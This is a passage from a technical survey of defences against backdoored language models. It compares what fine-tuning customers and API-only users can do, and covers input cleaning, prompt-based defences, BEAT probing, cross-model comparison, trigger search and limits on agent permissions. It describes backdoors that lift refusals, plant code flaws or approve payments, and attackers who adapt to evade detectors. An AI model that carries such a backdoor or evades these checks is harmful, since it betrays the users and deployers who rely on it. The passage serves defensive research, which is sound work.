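A developer can use every method in the table, although partition voting is practical only for fine-tuning. Developers also save checkpoints during training, and these can serve as reference models. If a developer adds a contractor's dataset in the last stage of training and later suspects it, the checkpoint from just before that stage can't contain a backdoor from the contractor's data, though it may contain one from pretraining.

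A company that downloads a checkpoint can't filter the original data or divide it among voting models. It can do both with any data it adds itself, and it can apply smoothing, erasure and scanning to the model. If the checkpoint was fine-tuned from a public model, the company may be able to use that model as a reference.

Even with the access it needs, the company may not have enough hardware to run these defences. Min and colleagues ran CROW on a graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model's weights take up 26 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, so the company would need 50 such processors just to hold them, and more for the activations and gradients. The published tests of CROW and the scanner also provide little evidence about models that large, since none of the models tested had more than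 14 billion parameters.

### What a fine-tuning service leaves to the customer

A customer of a fine-tuning service can change a model without seeing inside it. The customer uploads samples, the provider trains a private copy of its model on them, and the customer sends prompts to that copy. OpenAI's documentation page *Create fine-tuning job* shows a request that specifies a model and a training file. The settings are the batch size (how many samples go into each update), a learning-rate multiplier and the number of epochs. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* lists the same settings and a random seed.

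OpenAI offers three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the answers in the file, and reinforcement fine-tuning favours answers that a grader scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to a prompt x, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

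Here p_θ is the probability the model gives an answer, p_0 is the probability it gave before fine-tuning, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The customer chooses the prompts, the answers and β, which controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss depends only on the probabilities of texts the customer supplied. CROW's penalty depends on activations, and BEEAR adds a vector to them, so a customer can't reproduce either method by writing a training file.

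The customer can still filter their own data before uploading it. Filters that need only the text work as usual. To compute scores that need activations, the customer could fine-tune a small open model on the same samples, although poison that stands out in one model's activations may not stand out in another's.

The customer could also use partition voting, by dividing the samples into ten parts, ordering a fine-tuned model for each and taking the majority answer. Three added samples could not overturn a nine-to-one vote, even if the leading answer loses ties. But this guarantee holds only if the same data always produce the same model, and according to Microsoft's documentation, jobs with the same seed and settings "may differ in rare cases". Every answer would also require ten requests, and the vote would protect only against poison in the uploaded samples.

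The obvious defence against a backdoor already in the provider's model is to fine-tune on clean samples, but this works unevenly. In Min and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-13B, fine-tuning on 100 clean samples cut the attack success rate of one refusal backdoor from 90.9% to 1.1%, but that of another only from 91.5% to 85.3%. A customer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which result to expect.

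Planting a harmless backdoor and then removing it, as Huang and colleagues did with agents, might work better. The customer would need one training file to teach the model a harmless response to a new trigger and another to teach it to answer normally despite that trigger. The provider would have to allow a second round of training on the same copy of the model. The customer also couldn't use the extra loss that Locphylax adds for more complete overwriting, because it depends on activations. Huang and colleagues worked with an open model, so their results may not carry over to a commercial service.

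Fewer customers will have these options at OpenAI. The company is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, according to a note added on 8 May 2026 to its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). According to an email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

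Microsoft, by contrast, extended fine-tuning of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, for current customers in February 2026, according to the company blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). A customer who loses access to fine-tuning can keep using a hosted model with only API access, or switch to an open model and use its weights for smoothing, erasure and scanning.

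### Where each method stops for an API-only customer

A customer with only API access can't complete any of the five methods. Filtering is impossible because the customer doesn't have the training data. Partition voting requires several models trained on separate data. Asking one hosted model the same question 100 times is no substitute, because if the model has a backdoor, all 100 answers come from the same compromised weights.

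CROW begins by running clean text through the model, which the customer can do. But the provider returns only the answer, not the activations, so the customer can't compute the consistency loss or the gradient needed to alter the embeddings. An API that accepts only text also wouldn't accept altered embeddings, and the customer can't update the model's weights. Similarly, for BEEAR, the customer could write the examples of safe and unwanted answers, but couldn't add a shift to the activations or train the model to resist it.

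Microsoft's scanner starts by prompting the model with only the marker that precedes a user's message. A customer may not be able to do this through an API, which can add the marker and other text automatically. Even if the model leaked its poisoned samples, the customer would need its attention weights to rank the candidate triggers as the scanner does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) confirms that the scanner doesn't work on models available only through an API.

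Some APIs return output probabilities as well as text. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box defences from grey-box defences, which use a model's output probabilities, and black-box defences, which use only the output text. With full probabilities, a customer could compute every term in the scanner's score except the attention term.

These limits are practical, because an honest provider that trained its own model has the data, activations, gradients and weights, and could run all five defences itself. It could even offer CROW's penalty as a training option without showing customers any activations. But customers can't count on the provider being honest. Yi and colleagues consider an attacker who makes a backdoored model available only through an API, partly to make the backdoor harder to defend against.

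### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There is also a theoretical limit on what anyone can learn by sending queries. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a malicious company that trains a classifier for a client. They proved that, if one-way functions exist, the company can add to any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can detect through queries. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, because recovering the primes from their product appears to be very hard. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

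"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ one with the backdoor. For every efficient test D that can only send queries,

$$\Big|\Pr\big[D^{h}\text{ raises an alarm}\big]-\Pr\big[D^{\tilde h}\text{ raises an alarm}\big]\Big|\le \varepsilon(n)$$

where n is a security parameter that the attacker can increase, much like the length of an encryption key. The bound ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. A test that flags 5% of honest classifiers would therefore flag almost exactly 5% of those with the backdoor, which is no better than choosing at random. Even a client who could query both versions would have no efficient way to find an input on which they differ.

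A client with the weights might notice the backdoor, because this construction doesn't hide its mechanism from someone who examines the network. But without the attacker's secret key, the client still couldn't efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor.

For some simple models, the backdoor can stay hidden even from a client who has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for random Fourier features, a method that gives a network one hidden layer with random weights and trains only the output layer. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. Nobody has tampered with the training data in this case, so a filter has no poisoned examples to find. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE would fail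 too, unless they could solve the lattice problems.

The theorems do not show that ordinary poisoning is undetectable. They assume an attacker who trains the classifier or modifies it directly, whereas someone who adds poisoned documents to a web corpus controls neither the training procedure nor the final weights. They also concern classifiers with two possible outputs, not models that generate text, and they prove only that undetectable backdoors can exist. Many backdoors from poisoned data respond to inexact versions of the trigger, which gives a tester more chances to find them.

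Given the success of spectral methods, Goldwasser and colleagues expected that poisoned data would probably not produce a backdoor undetectable to someone with full access. Granziol and *Phantom Transfer* have since described poison that such methods can miss, but this is much weaker than a proof that every efficient method must fail.

A client who can't detect a backdoor might try to destroy it by fine-tuning, but this may also fail. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the loss. The backdoor would survive fine-tuning, although the network would look suspicious to a client who noticed that training had no effect.

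The client could instead ask the company for a cryptographic proof that it followed an agreed training procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the client must also check that the company did not manipulate the random numbers. This approach suits a client who only rents computing power, but it is much harder to use when the client relies on the company's expertise to design the training.

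### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which two of these researchers later co-wrote, shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper's methods need only queries, so they would work through an API, but they depend on the correct answers following a simple mathematical pattern.

Suppose the correct output is 3x + 2, and an attacker has made the model return 100 for x = 4 instead of 14. The defender knows that the correct outputs lie on a straight line, but not which line. They query the model at two random points, say x = 1 and x = 2, and get 5 and 8. The line through these points gives 14 at x = 4. The attacker's change has no effect because the defender never queries the model at that point.

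Some of the random points may also be corrupted, so the defender repeats the process with other pairs and takes the median. If 5% of points are corrupted, at least 90% of pairs contain no corrupted point. The chance that most of 25 independent pairs contain a corrupted point is less than one in a million.

The weakness of this approach is that it magnifies small errors. If the model had returned 4.9 and 8.1 instead of 5 and 8, the estimate at x = 4 would have been 14.5, so errors of 0.1 would have become an error of 0.5. The problem gets worse with more input variables. For 1,000 variables, the basic method for linear functions guarantees an answer within 1 of the correct one only if the model is accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. However, the number of queries does not grow with the number of variables, whereas learning the function from scratch would take at least roughly as many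 samples as there are variables.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a method for polynomials, where errors can grow even faster. They can produce a complete clean model for functions they call Fourier-heavy, which take yes-or-no inputs and include decision trees of limited depth. This requires both queries and some new samples with trustworthy labels.

These guarantees hold however the attacker built the backdoor, if the model is accurate enough on ordinary inputs. The defender can check its accuracy with a random labelled sample. But the correct answers must also be close to a permitted kind of function, and the inputs must follow a suitable known distribution, such as one in which every allowed input is equally likely. The paper shows that no method can give such guarantees for every distribution. It describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

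A hosted model that predicts a number from a few measurements might come close to meeting these conditions, but a chatbot does not, because no known formula gives the right answer to one prompt from the answers to random other prompts.

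## What a defender with only an API can do

A customer who can only send prompts to a chatbot can't repair the model but can control what goes into each request and what happens to each answer. The defences in this section therefore leave the backdoor in place and try either to stop it from acting or to detect when it has acted. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, point out that these two aims need different metrics. Researchers judge the first kind of defence by the attack success rate (ASR) and how accurate the model remains, and the second by how many triggered inputs it misses and how many clean ones it wrongly flags. A defence of the first kind can succeed without revealing whether the model has a backdoor.

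### Cleaning the input

One approach is to remove the trigger before the input reaches the model. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does this with a small language model that the defender runs, GPT-2. It assumes that a trigger is out of place in the surrounding text, so that deleting it makes the text more predictable. Each word gets a suspicion score

$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and p_i its perplexity without word i. The defender deletes every word that scores above a threshold and sends the rest to the hosted model. To set the threshold, the defender lowers it as far as possible without hurting accuracy on clean samples.

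In the sentence "I really love cf this 3D movie", the trigger is "cf". Suppose the perplexity is 400 for the whole sentence, 90 without "cf" and 450 without "love". Then "cf" scores 310 and "love" scores −50, and a threshold of 100 removes only the trigger.

Qi and colleagues tested this filter on classifiers of film reviews, tweets and news. It lowered the ASR by 56 percentage points on average, and accuracy on clean text by about one point. For one film-review classifier whose trigger was a rare word, the ASR fell from 100% to 38%. The attack succeeded every time the filter missed the trigger, and 18% of the time when the filter removed it. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the ASR fell only to 76%, probably because deleting one word from a fluent sentence doesn't make the text much more predictable.

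The loss of accuracy can be much greater than one point. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports that ONION cut accuracy on film reviews from 95.3% to 56.2%, little better than guessing between positive and negative. ONION must also recompute the perplexity once for every word. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) found that this took longer as inputs grew, and that ONION could not stop attacks on a dataset of long reviews.

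Paraphrasing rewords the whole input instead of deleting parts of it. A common method is back-translation, which translates the text into another language and back in the hope of removing the trigger. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021) used German as the intermediate language.

In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared ONION with back-translation through Chinese. They planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B by poisoning 10% of its fine-tuning data. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on film reviews. The last column shows the results for their own method, which adds clean examples to the prompt.

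| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Back-translation | Clean examples with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.1% | 40.7% | 29.0% | 10.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.0% | 94.2% | 50.0% | 52.9% |
| Biblical style | 69.1% | 72.0% | 31.4% | 27.6% |
| Sentence structure | 100.0% | 96.3% | 33.8% | 40.5% |

ONION helped only against the rare-word trigger. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by 6 to 9 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for back-translation. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) and *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) likewise describe it as weak against triggers based on sentence structure and style. Fendley and colleagues give an example of a sentence-structure trigger, in which an attacker rewrites a sentence as "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The trigger is the opening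 clause, so ONION has no odd word to delete.

In tests by Mo and colleagues, back-translation cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the structural trigger by about two thirds, even though they write that such methods often leave sentence structure unchanged. The result depends on the data, and on a set of tweets the ASR for biblical style fell only from 75.7% to 63.6%.

If a trigger is a topic, it should survive any faithful paraphrase. Fendley and colleagues describe an attack on restaurant reviews triggered by the mention of a waitress, and a good paraphrase would still mention her. Long encoded strings can also survive, because paraphrasing tends to leave them unchanged. Customers also can't freely reword an input whose exact wording matters, such as a contract or source code.

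### Adding clean examples to the prompt

Mo and colleagues' method, defensive demonstrations, puts several worked examples before the input, such as film reviews with their correct labels, so that the model has a pattern to follow other than the trigger. The input is unchanged and still contains the trigger. The examples need correct answers, but the defender doesn't have to check them for triggers.

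The researchers tried random examples, examples similar to the input, and examples with ChatGPT-written explanations of their labels. The explanations usually helped most, while similar examples often did worse than random ones. In a task of sorting questions into six types, examples with explanations cut the attack success rate of a structural trigger from 100% to 0.2%, but accuracy fell from 97.2% to 88.6%.

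Each prompt contained five examples per label, so the task with six types of question needed 30. If an example takes 60 tokens, that adds 1,800 tokens to every request. The defender also has to know the task in advance, which is reasonable for a company that sorts customer complaints but not for a general chatbot.

A simpler method, which requires no examples, is to send a second request asking the model to reconsider its first answer. In tests on Llama-3-8B with the same four types of trigger, this cut the ASR from at least 95% to between 23% and 38%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

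*SLIP* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model's direct answer with a calculation. The prompt tells the model to pick out phrases relevant to the task and score each from 0 to 100. For film reviews, scores below 50 mean negative and the rest mean positive. The model then discards phrases whose scores lie far from the average and answers according to the average of those that remain:

$$E'=\{\,i:\;|s_i-\bar s|<\delta\,\},\qquad \text{final score}=\frac{1}{|E'|}\sum_{i\in E'}s_i$$

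Here s_i is the score of phrase i, s̄ is the average score, and δ is a cut-off the model sets for each input. Suppose a positive review contains a trigger for "negative", and the model scores two genuine phrases at 70 and 74 and the trigger at 0. The average is 48, which would make the answer "negative". The trigger's score is 48 points from the average, while the other two are 22 and 26 points away, so a cut-off of 30 removes only the trigger. The new average is 72, which makes the answer "positive".

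Wu and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude-3. With a clean example for each label, the average attack success rate (ASR) on classification tasks fell from 90.2% to 25.1%, compared with 54.5% for ONION. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 87.2%. Without examples, the ASR fell further, to 21.1%, but accuracy dropped to 75.3%. With examples, the average ASR was 29% for trigger words, 51% for triggers based on sentence structure and 5% for triggers based on meaning.

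These backdoors were instructions hidden in the system prompt, the text a provider places before the user's message. They weren't trained into the weights, so SLIP may work differently against poisoned training data. SLIP also relies on the compromised model to score its own trigger accurately. It needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it can't yet protect summaries or open-ended conversation.

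### Probing every input for a trigger

In *Probe Before You Talk*, Yi and colleagues propose BEAT, which works with open-ended answers but only against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The defender chooses a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, called the probe, and joins each user's input to it. If the input is a harmful request containing the trigger, the model usually stops refusing the probe too. Harmless inputs, and harmful ones without the trigger, have little effect on the refusal.

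An API that returns only text doesn't show the probability of a refusal, so the defender estimates the change from samples. BEAT collects K replies to the probe alone, Y₁ to Y_K, and K replies to the probe followed by the input x, Y′₁ to Y′_K. A small text-embedding model, which the defender runs, turns each reply into a vector v that represents its meaning. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two sets:

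$$D(x)=\min_{F}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}f_{ij}\Big(1-\cos\big(v(Y_i),v(Y'_j)\big)\Big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad f_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j}f_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_{i}f_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\ \text{ for every } j$$

The matrix F matches replies in one set to those in the other so that the total distance is as small as possible. In effect, the score is the average distance between matched replies.

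Yi and colleagues used ten replies of ten tokens each. Suppose the model refuses the probe all ten times, two refusals typically differ by 0.1, and a refusal and a compliant reply differ by 0.8. A harmless input that leaves nine refusals and one compliant reply scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. A triggered input that leaves one refusal and nine compliant replies scores 0.73, so a threshold of 0.3 would separate the two inputs.

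Ten tokens are enough because models normally refuse at the start of a reply. Longer samples made detection slightly worse because they include the reasons for refusing, which vary. The researchers tried ten harmful requests and chose the one that produced the most consistent replies as the probe.

BEAT was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, each with three backdoors planted by fine-tuning and triggered by a word, a phrase or a long passage. It was also tested on five versions of Llama-2-7B with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, BEAT caught every triggered input. A version of ONION adapted for detection caught about half on average, and a detector based on back-translation did no better. BEAT also worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

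With its threshold set from clean inputs alone, as a real defender would have to set it, BEAT caught 99% to 100% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of clean ones. An application could send flagged inputs to a different model instead of rejecting them.

The defender can store the replies to the probe sent on its own, so each new input requires only ten short replies. Generating the ten together on Llama-3.1-8B took 0.67 seconds, compared with 2.78 seconds one at a time. If an API can't return several replies to one prompt, the defender may have to pay for the input ten times. For a 10,000-token document, that would mean paying for 100,000 input tokens before the model begins the real answer.

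Joining the probe to an input can disturb a trigger based on sentence structure. BEAT's AUROC (the probability that a triggered input scores higher than a clean one) was 93.7% for such a trigger, compared with an average of 99.6% in the main tests. Using three probes raised the AUROC for this trigger to 96.5%.

Yi and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about BEAT. One trained the model to begin triggered answers with a refusal and then comply. This lowered the AUROC to 47%, about the same as guessing, but sampling 50 tokens instead of ten restored it to 96%. Another trained the model to keep refusing the defender's exact probe even when the trigger was present, which lowered the AUROC to 43%. The researchers consider this attack unrealistic because the defender can keep the probe secret and change it often. But in their scenario the attacker publishes the model behind an API, and whoever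 runs that API may be able to read the probe in every request. An honest provider might also object to an account that keeps sending harmful requests.

BEAT's main limitation is that it detects only the loss of refusals. A backdoor that makes the model insert flaws into code or disparage a politician would probably not change its reply to the probe. The method also can't work on a model that seldom refuses anything.

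### Comparing answers from different models

A customer can also send the same input to models from different developers and compare the answers. The customer doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour, because a trigger that works on one model is unlikely to work on another that was trained independently.

Suppose a defender sends yes-or-no questions to three models and takes the majority answer. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. If a trigger makes one model give the wrong answer, the majority is wrong only when at least one of the other two also errs, which happens 19% of the time. A defender who used only the backdoored model would get the wrong answer every time. But disagreement between models is weak evidence of a backdoor, because any two of these models disagree on 18% of ordinary questions.

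Commercial models are not fully independent of one another. Developers train on some of the same web pages, so one set of poisoned documents could reach several models. Two products built on the same open model could also share any backdoor it contains. Comparing commercial models therefore comes with no guarantee, unlike partition voting.

Longer answers are harder to compare, because two good answers may share hardly a sentence. The customer could use another model as a judge, but if the trigger is a topic, the judge's input will contain it too. Agents are easier to compare in one respect, because the customer can compare actions instead of wording. If two coding agents edit the same file but only one also downloads a program, a person can inspect the download.

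*CleanGen* (2024), the most effective method in the BackdoorLLM benchmark, compares the suspect model with a reference model one token at a time. If the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, such as 90% against 1%, the token may come from a backdoor, and CleanGen replaces it with one from the reference model.

CleanGen needs more than strict API-only access. The defender needs the suspect model's token probabilities and a reference model to compare them with, and must be able to change a token and have the suspect model continue from there. Some APIs provide part of this access. Ideally, the two models would also split text into tokens in the same way. A customer with a trusted model of equal quality could use that instead, so CleanGen makes most sense when the reference model is weaker.

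### Testing a model before adopting it

A defender cannot feasibly try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, strings of three tokens. At 1,000 queries a second, trying each string once would take about 4,000 years.

Testing single tokens takes far fewer queries. A list of 24,000 tokens like the one in ToxScreen, with 150 prompts for each, takes 3.6 million queries, or one hour at 1,000 queries a second. At a more realistic ten queries a second, it takes about four days. Testing single tokens can also reveal some longer triggers, because many backdoors respond to part of a trigger. But the customer has to know which behaviour to look for, and in theory an attacker who controls the model can build a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

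Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tried to make the model produce its own trigger. The tester sends an ordinary question, then sends each answer back as the next input in a new conversation, up to ten times. The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to name a type of attack, such as a data breach, in response to certain requests. They ran this loop 20 times on each model, starting from ordinary prompts such as "Tell me a joke".

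The loops exposed the backdoor in five of the six models. Only 23 of the 120 chains (19%) did so, but one success is enough to expose a model. If each chain has a 5% chance of success and the chains are independent, 20 chains have a 64% chance of at least one success. Sending the same prompt ten times exposed a backdoor for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

In one chain that began with "What is Python?", the model started generating questions about what help the user needed. At the eighth step it generated a request for database credentials, which triggered the backdoor at the ninth. Hasan and Hossain explain that a model which receives its own output as a user's message tends to generate what a user would write. In their fine-tuning data, 80% of the users' messages were triggers.

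This makes the result hard to apply to real attacks, which usually poison a far smaller share of the data. The researchers did not test realistic rates, and they acknowledge that the method could work much less well at those rates. The tester must also recognise the malicious output, which was easy here because the backdoors produced fixed labels.

Two chains raised false alarms on the six clean models. Hasan and Hossain report this as 0.17% of queries, but both alarms were for the same model, so a tester would have wrongly rejected one clean model in six. Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms and still exposed the same five backdoored models, with 60% fewer queries. The researchers chose this cut-off after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other models.

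Two earlier methods have better published results but stricter requirements. ICLScan puts a few examples of a new, harmless backdoor into a prompt that otherwise contains correct examples. A model that already has a backdoor picks up the new one far more readily than a clean model does. This separated backdoored models from clean ones almost perfectly with 10 to 20 queries, but the tester must know what type of output the attacker wants. BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, by looking for sequences in which each token makes the next unusually likely. It achieved an AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models but needs token probabilities.

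### Evidence from the supplier and limits on damage

Customers can ask a provider for evidence they can't gather through the API, such as records of where its training data came from and test results showing the share of realistic poisoned data its filters catch. Neither would reveal a change made to the weights after training.

An independent auditor can check more than an API customer can if the provider grants access to the weights, activations and training records. The auditor could run a trigger scanner, compare the model with earlier checkpoints and publish the results without revealing the weights or data. The audit covers only the version examined, so the customer also needs the provider to confirm that the API serves that version and to warn them before changing it.

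The customer can also limit what the model's output can do. Suppose a company lets a customer-service agent issue refunds of up to $50 each and $1,000 a day, and separate software enforces both limits. A backdoor that makes the agent approve every refund can then cost at most $1,000 a day, whatever the trigger is. A company can also run a coding agent on an isolated machine with no passwords or internet access, and have a person approve its changes.

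Separating these powers from untrusted text also helps. An agent that reads emails from strangers gives an attacker an easy way to deliver a trigger, so it shouldn't also be able to make payments on its own. These limits work less well when the harm is in the answer itself. A biased summary can do harm without any special permissions, and a reviewer may mistake a planted security flaw for an ordinary error.

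If something goes wrong, the customer may be able to use records of the inputs and outputs to find what the harmful cases had in common. The customer can then block the suspected trigger and report it to the provider, who can use it to repair the model.
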